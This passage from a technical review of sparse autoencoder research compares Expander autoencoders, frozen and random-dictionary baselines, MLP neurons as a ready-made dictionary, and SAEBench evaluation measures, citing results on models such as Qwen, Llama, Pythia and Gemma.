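The hierarchical autoencoder and the mixture of factor analysers use extra weights to describe each activation. The Expander autoencoder (Mendoza-Smith, 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*) saves weights by letting each feature use only a few of the activation's numbers, while keeping a wide, undivided dictionary. A dense autoencoder with equally few weights needs a much narrower dictionary. On the two larger language models in the study, the narrow dense dictionary usually did better, though Mendoza-Smith rightly argues that narrowing the dictionary changes the problem as well as the number of weights.

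### Features that use a few coordinates

Mendoza-Smith writes *m* for the number of coordinates in an activation, *n* for the width, and *d*, which earlier meant the length of the activation, for the number of coordinates each feature may use. The method picks *d* coordinates at random for each feature before training and keeps the feature's other weights at zero, so the decoder learns *dn* values instead of *mn*. TopK selects the active features as usual, with *k* = 64 in the main experiments.

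For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, *m* is 2,048 and *n* is 16,384. With *d* = 7, the decoder has 7 × 16,384 = 114,688 learned values, 293 times fewer than the 33.6 million in a dense decoder. The encoder adds only biases, because each feature's direction is also its encoder row. The dense baseline learns a separate encoder, so the Expander has about 500 times fewer learned values in total. A user also has to store the chosen coordinates, or the random seed that generates them.

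### What an expander guarantees

A wide dictionary can often describe the same activation in several ways. In the five-feature toy dictionary from earlier, (4, −3) is 4 times right plus 3 times down, and also 5 times the feature (0.8, −0.6). If up to two features may be active, both descriptions are allowed, and the activation alone doesn't determine which is correct.

The Expander's design comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. Lines drawn from each feature to the coordinates it uses form a graph. The graph is an expander if every small set of features touches nearly as many different coordinates as it could, meaning that any set of *s* features, up to some maximum size, touches at least (1 − ε)*ds* coordinates. With *d* = 7 and ε = 0.1, any ten features must touch at least 63 of a possible 70 coordinates. A random choice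 of coordinates gives an expander with high probability if *d* and *m* are large enough, and *Robust Sparse Recovery with Sparse Bernoulli matrices via Expanders* (2021) derives how large they must be.

Mendoza-Smith proves that no two different sets of *k* or fewer coefficients can produce the same activation if the graph is an expander for sets of up to 2*k* features and

2β²ε < 1

Here β is √*d* times the largest weight in any feature, with every feature scaled to length one. It equals 1 if each feature spreads its weight evenly over its *d* coordinates, and √*d* if some feature puts all its weight on one. The proof considers the difference between two codes, which involves at most 2*k* features. For both codes to give the same activation, these features would have to cancel at every coordinate. Expansion leaves too few shared coordinates for that, and a low β prevents a feature from concentrating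 its weight on the shared ones. *Efficient and Robust Compressed Sensing using High-Quality Expander Graphs* (2008) contains a similar result for weights of 0 and 1.

The trained autoencoders do not meet this condition. On the small language model Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 coordinates, 128 features with *d* = 7 have 896 connections between them. A typical random set of 128 features touches about 424 coordinates, so ε has to be at least 0.53, and the condition fails even with perfectly uniform weights. Larger values of *d* raise this minimum further. Mendoza-Smith measured the relevant quantities on Pythia-70M and found them well above the threshold at every setting. He presents the theorem as motivation for the design. The theorem also assumes that an activation is exactly a sum of *k* features, which no real dictionary achieves.

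### Storage against fidelity

The table shows loss recovered, averaged over three training runs, for dictionaries of 16,384 features.

| | Expander, *d* = 7 | Expander, *d* = 30 | Expander, *d* = 102 | Full dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned decoder values | 0.11 million | 0.49 million | 1.67 million | 33.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 0.828 | 0.894 | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.875 | 0.821 (one run failed) | 0.884 | 0.936 |
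| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 6 | 0.576 | 0.743 | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 0.608 | 0.707 | 0.758 | 0.958 |

The headline result is for layer 12 of Qwen, where the smallest Expander's loss recovered is 0.828, or 84% of the dense autoencoder's 0.983. As with the Gated autoencoders, a high percentage on the residual stream can still mean a large increase in loss. The dense autoencoder's reconstruction raises Qwen's loss by about 0.23, while the Expander's raises it by about 2.35, ten times as much. The Expander's reconstructions also miss more than half of the activation's squared length, compared with roughly a quarter for the dense ones. On Llama, the smallest Expander's loss recovered is only 61% to 63% of the dense autoencoder's.

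Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder accounts for little of the Expander's drop in quality. On Pythia-70M, a dense dictionary with shared weights recovered 0.937, compared with 0.947 for one with separate weights and 0.817 for the Expander with *d* = 7.

### What happens when the dense dictionary shrinks

A dense dictionary with as many decoder values as the Expander has

n′ = dn/m

features. For Qwen with *d* = 30, that is 30 × 16,384 / 2,048 = 240. With *d* = 102 it is 816, and with *d* = 7 it is 56, fewer than the 64 features that TopK has to select.

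Mendoza-Smith argues that recovering a sparse code with these dictionaries is a different problem from recovering one with the original. The original has eight features for every coordinate, while the one with 240 features has more than eight coordinates for every feature. In compressed sensing, whether a sparse code can be recovered depends on such ratios, so a comparison that changes them tests more than the placement of the weights. The study's main controls therefore hold *m*, *n*, *k* and *d* fixed.

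Narrowing the dictionary does change the problem, but it makes the code easier to recover. If a dictionary has fewer features than coordinates, and no feature is a combination of the others, each reconstruction has exactly one code, however many features are active. The narrow dictionary loses coverage, since its 240 features can span only 240 of the 2,048 dimensions. Its features are also even less sparse than those of the 768-feature baselines in the Scale comparison. With 64 of 240 active, an average feature is active on 27% of tokens, compared with 0.4% in the full dictionary.

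Mendoza-Smith nevertheless trained narrow dense dictionaries as a check. On Pythia-70M, the Expander recovered 0.10 to 0.21 more of the loss than they did at every budget. On the larger models, the dense dictionaries did better. At layer 12, they led by 0.012 with 240 features and 0.026 with 816 on Qwen, and by 0.060 and 0.115 on Llama. The paper's text puts the lead on Qwen at about 0.01, but its figures for layer 24 give 0.090 with 240 features (0.057 without the failed Expander run) and 0.062 with 816.

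The change in the problem does not explain this pattern. A dictionary of 240 features covers nearly half of Pythia's 512 dimensions but only an eighth of Qwen's, so narrowing the dictionary should have hurt more on Qwen. The dense dictionaries also did surprisingly poorly on Pythia. With *d* = 200, the formula allows 1,600 features with shared weights, three times the number of dimensions. That dictionary must have recovered about 0.80 or less, although the full one recovered 0.937. On Qwen, cutting the dictionary from 16,384 features to 816 lowered recovery by only 0.038. The narrow dictionaries on Pythia may have trained badly.

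On Qwen, by contrast, short training probably hurt the wide dictionaries. Every autoencoder trained on 200,000 different activations, which is 12 per feature at a width of 16,384 and 833 per feature at a width of 240. Koriagin and colleagues needed about 1,200 per feature. At layer 24, the dense dictionary with 816 features did better than the full dense one on both reconstruction error and loss recovered. A wide dictionary could copy the narrow one and leave its other features unused, so its worse results point to insufficient training, though Mendoza-Smith suggests that activations at that layer occupy fewer dimensions.

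The parameter counts may not match exactly either, because the study's standard dense baseline has a separate encoder. If the narrow baselines on Qwen and Llama also had one, they had about twice as many learned weights as the Expander, and a baseline that exactly matched the Expander at *d* = 30 would have had only 120 features.

There is no comparison at *d* = 7 because Mendoza-Smith excludes dense dictionaries with 2*k* or fewer features. Mendoza-Smith counts the Expander's ability to work at that budget as an advantage, which it may be for interpretability. But 56 always-active directions would be a legitimate competitor on reconstruction, and nobody has reported how well they do.

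### The amortisation gap

Mendoza-Smith attributes much of the Expander's deficit on the larger models to its one-step encoder, which may miss the correct code even when only one exists. The difference between the encoder's code and the best code for the same activation and dictionary is called the amortisation gap. The term comes from statistics, where amortising means training one function to handle every input instead of solving each case from scratch.

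O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard encoder must have an amortisation gap when there are more features (*n*) than activation coordinates (*m*) and at least two features can be active at once. This holds even when an ideal search could recover every code. The encoder's *n* scores are a linear function of the activation, so they can vary in only *m* independent ways, which is too few for a single cut-off to identify every combination of active features correctly.

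Orthogonal matching pursuit is a slower method that builds the code one feature at a time. As an example, we can use it to encode the activation (7, −4) with *k* = 2, using the same five-feature toy dictionary as before, with its diagonal feature (0.8, −0.6).

- A one-step encoder that uses the features' own directions, without biases, gives the diagonal feature a score of 8 and the rightward feature a score of 7. It selects both, counts the rightward part twice and returns (13.4, −4.8), a squared error of 41.6.
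- Matching pursuit also starts with the diagonal feature, but then subtracts 8 × (0.8, −0.6) from the activation. This leaves (0.6, 0.8), for which the upward feature scores highest. The result is (6.4, −4), a squared error of 0.36.
- Orthogonal matching pursuit selects the same two features but recalculates all the coefficients after each selection. With 8.75 for the diagonal feature and 1.25 for the upward one, it reconstructs (7, −4) exactly.

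Gradient pursuit, the search that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used to compare Gated and ReLU dictionaries, replaces the exact recalculation with an approximation that takes less computation. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best code, because they do not undo early choices that turn out to be wrong.

Mendoza-Smith applied orthogonal matching pursuit to the trained dictionaries, without changing them. The table shows loss recovered at layer 12 of both models.

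| Expander and narrow dense dictionary | Expander: encoder | Expander: search | Dense: encoder | Dense: search | Dense lead: encoder | Dense lead: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, *d* = 30 and 240 features | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.012 | −0.005 |
| Qwen, *d* = 102 and 816 features | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Llama, *d* = 30 and 240 features | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.772 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
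| Llama, *d* = 102 and 816 features | 0.758 | 0.798 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.115 | 0.082 |

At *d* = 30, the search almost removes the dense dictionary's lead on Llama and reverses it on Qwen. At *d* = 102, more than two-thirds of the lead remains on both models, so the encoder cannot be the main cause there. The search helps the smallest Expander most, raising its loss recovered from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama.

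The narrow dense dictionaries gain almost nothing because they have fewer features than coordinates. Their features can therefore be close to perpendicular, and a one-step encoder is exact when features are perpendicular. In a dictionary with eight features per coordinate, some features must overlap. The encoder's errors are therefore partly due to the dictionary's width, and anyone who uses the Expander with its own encoder has to accept them.

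Avoiding it takes a lot of computation. On one graphics processor, the encoder for Pythia with *d* = 7 handled 1.8 million tokens per second, and the full search handled about 13,000. Selecting four features at a time raised the search's speed to 54,000 with nearly the same error. Speed fell sharply as *d* grew, and Mendoza-Smith recommends the search only for offline analysis. So at *d* = 30 the two designs have similar parameter counts and recover nearly the same loss, but only if the Expander's user accepts a much slower encoder.

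### Better codes from the same dictionary

A search can improve reconstruction without finding the right features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated data from known features and compared two dictionaries using FISTA, a search that repeatedly adjusts all the coefficients at once. FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but with one learned by a sparse autoencoder it did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong. *Beyond SAEs* likewise found that searching for better coefficients helped less as the dictionary got worse.

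These findings are compatible with the Expander results, which measure reconstruction rather than recovery of the true features. In a 2024 Google DeepMind progress update by Conmy, Nanda and others, Lewis Smith compared coefficients from gradient pursuit with those from an encoder. For one sample feature, the coefficients agreed closely when the feature was strongly active but hardly at all when it was weakly active. A reader suggested that much of the improvement from gradient pursuit might come from uninterpretable adjustments to these weak activations. Nobody has checked whether this applies to the Expander.

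Training a dictionary with a search may be more useful than adding the search afterwards. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA to train a dictionary of 16,384 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers using its coefficients were more accurate than those using a TopK autoencoder's on all eight text datasets, by 1.2 percentage points on average. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit as the encoder, so the codes are computed the same way during training and afterwards. A non-iterative encoder can also improve on the standard one. When O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on GPT-2, an encoder with one hidden layer produced features whose descriptions predicted their activity with a median F1 score of 0.83. The standard encoder and an iterative method both scored about 0.6, though the researchers had not tuned the iterative method well.

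### Does the random pattern matter?

Two controls on Pythia-70M keep the width, *k* and *d* the same and change only which coordinates the features use.

The clustered control divides the coordinates into separate blocks of *d* and assigns each feature to one block. With *d* = 7, this produces 73 blocks, each shared by about 56 features. Features in the same block all use the same coordinates, so the graph is far from an expander. The pruned control starts from a trained dense dictionary, keeps the *d* largest weights in each feature and trains those further.

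| | *d* = 7 | *d* = 50 | *d* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander: loss recovered | 0.817 | 0.859 | 0.902 |
| Clustered: loss recovered | 0.810 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| Pruned: loss recovered | 0.829 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Expander: dead features | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Clustered: dead features | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.2% |

Mendoza-Smith concludes that diverse sets of coordinates keep features in use, citing the increase in dead features at *d* = 200. The paper calls this a roughly hundredfold increase, but 0.7% to 6.2% is about ninefold. The control is also flawed at that setting, because only two blocks of 200 fit into 512 coordinates and no feature can use the remaining 112. The clustered dictionary therefore cannot reconstruct variation in those 112 coordinates, more than a fifth of the activation, which could explain its poor result even if diversity has no effect.

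At *d* = 7 and *d* = 50, where the blocks cover nearly all the coordinates, the clustered dictionary reconstructs about as well as the Expander. It leaves more features dead, but not enough to make much difference. The expander property therefore seems to contribute little to reconstruction in the most compressed settings.

The pruned dictionary does better than the Expander at every *d*, and at *d* = 200 it nearly matches the dense dictionary it came from. Coordinates selected through training are evidently better than random ones. However, this control trained for twice as many steps as the Expander, and it needs memory for the full dense dictionary during the first half of training. Training an Expander for 10,000 steps instead of 5,000 would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra training.

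### Fixed width as a fair or favourable choice

Keeping the width fixed is right for testing where a feature's weights should go, as the clustered and pruned controls do, but it favours a claim about storage. Someone with room for half a million decoder values can divide them among any combination of features and coordinates, and has no reason to use 16,384 features unless those features are useful.

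Comparing autoencoders by width also counts every feature equally, even though a dense feature can point in any direction and one with only seven nonzero coordinates cannot. If Qwen represents a concept by a direction spread evenly over its 2,048 coordinates, the best seven-coordinate feature has a cosine similarity of only √(7/2,048), or about 0.06, with that direction. The Expander would have to combine many features to reproduce the concept.

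The strongest argument for width would be that the Expander's many features are easier to interpret than a few dense ones. Mendoza-Smith had two language models rate the coherence of 25 features from each of three dictionaries for Pythia-70M on a scale of 1 to 5, with the source hidden. Features from the full dense dictionary averaged 3.59, Expander features with *d* = 200 averaged 3.72, and those with *d* = 7 averaged 2.83. The difference between the first two averages is too small to be meaningful with so few features. The test did not include a narrow dense dictionary, so it does not show whether the extra width improves interpretability at equal storage.

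At each budget, the study compares only the two ends of the range, many features with few coordinates each and few features with all coordinates. For Qwen, 491,520 decoder values could store 16,384 features with 30 coordinates each, 4,096 with 120, 2,048 with 240, or 240 with all 2,048. Training all four at several values of *k*, with enough data for the widest, would show which makes the best use of that storage.

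## Untrained dictionaries and the network's own neurons as baselines

A random dictionary of the same size as the trained one tests whether training found any structure that the evaluation can detect, which the earlier comparisons between trained dictionaries do not test. If random features score as well as trained ones, a high score is no evidence that the trained features are meaningful. The network's own neurons are also a useful baseline because they already form a dictionary and need no further training. A learned dictionary is worth training only if it improves on them.

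### Freezing half of an autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream while keeping parts of them at or near random values.

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions, and only its encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder rows. Training can change each feature's threshold and direction, but not the pattern the feature responds to.
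- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions that can move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

Each version had the same width as a fully trained autoencoder (73,728 features) and trained on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order and with the same settings. L0 and candidate features were therefore also equal. Freezing either matrix removes about 170 million of the 340 million learned weights. This difference is intended, because the purpose of the control is to remove what the autoencoder learned.

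The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12, with an L0 of 160. In probing, a classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as sentiment or a programming language, from one or five features, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing score comes from the RAVEL test, and averages how often an edit changes the targeted fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

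| | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also used automatic descriptions to test 200 features from each autoencoder, as Mudide and colleagues did for Switch features. Predictions based on the descriptions were 88% accurate for Soft-Frozen features and 90% accurate for trained ones. The researchers conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, so standard evaluations are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of sparse autoencoders.

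Saying that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because no single baseline matches them on every test. The paper's summary uses the best baseline for each test, the Frozen Decoder for probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing. Across three layers in two language models, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-feature probing and editing. The other 19 are weak evidence that the designs are equal, since each design had only three runs.

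### What the frozen versions can still learn

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when and how strongly a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and not on the feature's direction. The Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder, so its good probing score doesn't show that random features track concepts. The Frozen Encoder is the better control for these tests, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while trained features averaged 0.90.

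In single-feature probing, the Frozen Encoder kept 62% of the trained autoencoder's margin over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that dictionary size alone can inflate this score, because some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. Probing therefore needs a control dictionary of the same width.

Training can still move the Soft-Frozen Decoder's random directions substantially toward a concept. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to that point, whereas the closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any feature can align exactly with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a feature can be useful without exact alignment. When they raised the minimum similarity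 to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, while single-feature probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would never change the targeted fact but would always leave the others alone. The Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is only about 0.05 above that, a quarter of the trained autoencoder's margin. At layer 19, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.512 and its frozen versions scored 0.491 to 0.509. These scores are probably close together because even the trained features were of little use for editing there.

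A high L0 improves reconstruction with random directions too. By a rough calculation, subtracting the closest of 73,728 random directions from a vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions removes about 0.8% of its squared length. Doing this 160 times removes about 70%, even if the vector has no structure to learn, but doing it 32 times removes only about 22%. The study used L0 values from 80 to 320. Random dictionaries would probably look much worse at an L0 of 32, which many of the earlier comparisons used.

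The Frozen Decoder's directions also contained some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the covariance of real activations. This raised explained variance to 0.570, from 0.430 with uniformly random directions.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from features they chose. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave every autoencoder the correct width and L0.

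When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance could not be used to tell which dictionary contained more of the true features.

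These percentages count every feature equally, whether it is active on one input in 16 or one in 300,000. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. In this data, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The missing features would therefore matter little for describing a typical activation, but a lot for finding a rare concept. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory that a dictionary recovers common features first.

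TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs. The artificial features activated independently of one another, unlike features in real networks.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For each model size, the autoencoders had the same width, *k* and amount of training data.

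A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text had activated the feature. Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones in the larger models, but the gap was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models in 2023, and that another study had found one in models trained on chess.

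A random network can produce interpretable features because it still gives each word a consistent vector, and some of that consistency survives the later layers. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for "dog", and the description "the word dog" will predict it well. Heap and colleagues tested this by replacing each token's vector with new random noise every time the token occurred, and the descriptions' scores fell to near chance. They suggest that an autoencoder may be describing a random network faithfully, since such a network mostly preserves the structure of its input. In that case, an accurate description of a feature is not evidence that the network learned the concept.

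A different measurement did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's strongest activations across different tokens, which is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. The interpretability score did not capture this difference. A tie between a frozen dictionary and a trained one can likewise mean that the test is too weak to detect a difference.

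High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because features from the noise control had it too. An abstract feature should have a description that predicts when it activates, and its activity should not be tied to a single word.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

An MLP layer already builds its output as a sum of fixed directions:

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and wᵢ is its column in the layer's output matrix. This is the same calculation as an autoencoder's decoder, with neurons in place of features. The language model computes the coefficients anyway, and the sum is exact if it includes every neuron. What remains to be shown is whether a few neurons are enough for each token and whether a person can say what they do.

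Cammarata recounts that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations they include and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. Cammarata regards this as ordinary generalisation, but a stricter judge could call it two jobs.

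Cammarata's evidence against superposition is strongest for the image model Inception v1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. If the same number of neurons can be interpretable, a shortage of neurons cannot be why the original ones were hard to interpret.

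Tigges and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Another model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but random text is easy to reject, and closely related passages would be a harder test. The researchers also replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.

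Many neurons respond to several things, but this may matter less than it seems. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic project, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the name "John" for both. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

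In practical tests, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

All these results depend on the text used to test the neurons. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability matters most for unexpected behaviour, and proposes testing neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The same applies to learned dictionaries, so a comparison should test neurons and dictionaries on the same unusual text.

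### A small share can still be many neurons

Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero increased loss by only 2.9%. In each layer, this keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, plus the shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces it to 12%, or about 550 per layer.

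Across 23 open models held to the same 2.9% limit, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models without experts, so the smaller share did not leave a person with fewer neurons to read.

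The language model's router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective on those groups, so much of their selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. Modular autoencoders have the same problem, because their features are computed only on the tokens their router sends them. The test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

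Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. They used the neurons to trace circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. This is compatible with the large counts for Gemma 3, because a circuit has to include only what matters for one behaviour, whereas the pruning test has to preserve the model's predictions in general.

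### The residual stream has no neurons

The case for learned dictionaries is strongest in the residual stream, where researchers trained most of the autoencoders in the earlier comparisons. The residual stream has coordinates but no neurons of its own, and even a complete account of the MLP neurons would leave out the token's initial vector and what the attention layers added to it.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model to compress extra features into the residual stream but not into its neurons, partly because compression everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs it much more. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while dictionaries remain necessary for the residual stream.

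A dictionary could also be useful without superposition. A network's features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with its neurons, as in the earlier 45-degree example and the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A dictionary can then learn the rotation that separates the features. So evidence against superposition does not by itself show that neurons are the best units.

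Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The output directions of neurons from earlier layers might therefore work as a ready-made dictionary for the residual stream. A version of the Frozen Decoder could test this by using those directions instead of random ones and training only the encoder. If it scored nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder of the same width and L0, learning the directions would add little. Repeating the test with random directions at the same settings would show how much of the score came from having many directions to choose from.

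### Matching neurons with learned features

A fair comparison between neurons and autoencoder features has to be made at the same place in the network. Pruning neurons changes only what the MLP layers add and leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. An autoencoder on the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed up to that point, which is riskier. But Tigges and colleagues pruned every layer at once, while most autoencoder studies replace one activation at a time. A better comparison would reconstruct one MLP layer's output from a limited number of either neurons or learned features, and measure the increase in loss in each case.

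The number of active terms is harder to match, because keeping 550 neurons and using 32 autoencoder features are very different levels of sparsity. The comparison should cover a range of L0 values, with the same number of active neurons and features at each. The choice of neurons should also account for the length of their output directions, because a weakly active neuron with a long direction can contribute more than a strongly active one with a short direction. Autoencoder directions usually have length one, so their coefficients already measure the size of each feature's contribution.

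An autoencoder normally has many more candidate features than the layer has neurons. The larger number is part of what a learned dictionary offers, but a control with as many features as neurons would show how much of the dictionary's advantage comes from width. NR-SAE lacks a comparison with the experts' own neurons, which would be almost size-matched, with 704 neurons to 512 features.

Description length depends on both the number of active terms and the number of candidates they are chosen from. By the simple count in *Interpretability as Compression*, identifying one of about 4,600 neurons takes 12 bits, its strength takes 7, and its sign takes 1. The 550 neurons in a layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then take about 11,000 bits, as much as 480 features from a dictionary of 65,536, so the matching autoencoder would have *k* = 480. The advantage of using neurons is that they don't require training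 or storing a second dictionary.

Finally, a fair comparison requires putting the same effort into labelling neurons and learned features. Tigges and colleagues' agents could run experiments to understand a neuron, whereas feature descriptions are usually based on a short list of activating examples. Better descriptions might also improve the learned features' scores.

### A language model with readable outputs

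One study has compared a network's own units with learned features from the same site, although the units are coordinates of a layer's output, not neurons. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (*Mixture of Wide Experts*, 2026) built a small language model, MoWE, in which each expert can write to only one coordinate. Each layer has 768 coordinates and selects 38 experts per token, so at most 38 coordinates are active. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, every selected expert writes to all the coordinates, and their contributions overlap.

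Mankash and colleagues trained a dense model, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and MoWE on 10 billion tokens each, with about the same arithmetic per token. A language model then described each coordinate from examples that strongly activated it. The score measures how much better that description fits new examples than a description borrowed from another coordinate. The researchers repeated the test with TopK autoencoders trained on the layer outputs of the dense model and MoWE.

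| | Dense | MoWE | Ordinary mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 103.5 million | 274.2 million | 363.7 million |
| Loss in predicting text | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.22 |
| Score of the model's own coordinates | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |
| Score of autoencoder features | 0.489 | 0.556 | – |

A learned dictionary improved the score by 0.114 for the dense model but only 0.033 for MoWE. How much an autoencoder helps therefore depends on how readable the network already is. All 768 of the dense model's coordinates can be active at once, while a TopK autoencoder uses only a few features, so that comparison is unequal in sparsity. MoWE's own coordinates are also sparse, so sparsity cannot give the autoencoder as large an advantage there.

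Mankash and colleagues scored only one trained model of each kind, so the difference of 0.033 could partly reflect chance. MoWE also trades some performance for readability. It predicted text slightly better than the dense model but had more than twice as many parameters, and it predicted text much worse than the ordinary mixture-of-experts model, which used 3.3% more arithmetic per token.

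## What benchmarks can and cannot tell apart

Matching width and L0 cannot show whether a small gain, like the autoencoder's 0.033 on MoWE, is more than chance. If testing the same autoencoder twice changes its score by 0.05, a gain of 0.03 is no evidence that a new architecture is better. Even a score that stays the same across repeated tests can measure the wrong thing.

### Eight measures instead of one

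Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, objected that most new designs had competed on reconstruction at a given L0. They trained more than 200 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The autoencoders covered seven designs, none of them modular. Each went through eight tests, in four families:

- Reconstruction, measured by loss recovered.
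- Interpretability, measured by how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when it is active.
- Concept detection, which includes probing with a few features and a test for feature absorption.
- Disentanglement, or whether separate concepts have separate features. This family includes the RAVEL editing test and a test of whether suppressing certain features removes a model's knowledge of biology without harming its other knowledge.

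The two remaining disentanglement tests were new. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise a profession from examples in which profession and gender always coincide. The experimenter deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's gender bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the experimenter trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and deletes the features that matter most to one of them. The score is that classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the others.

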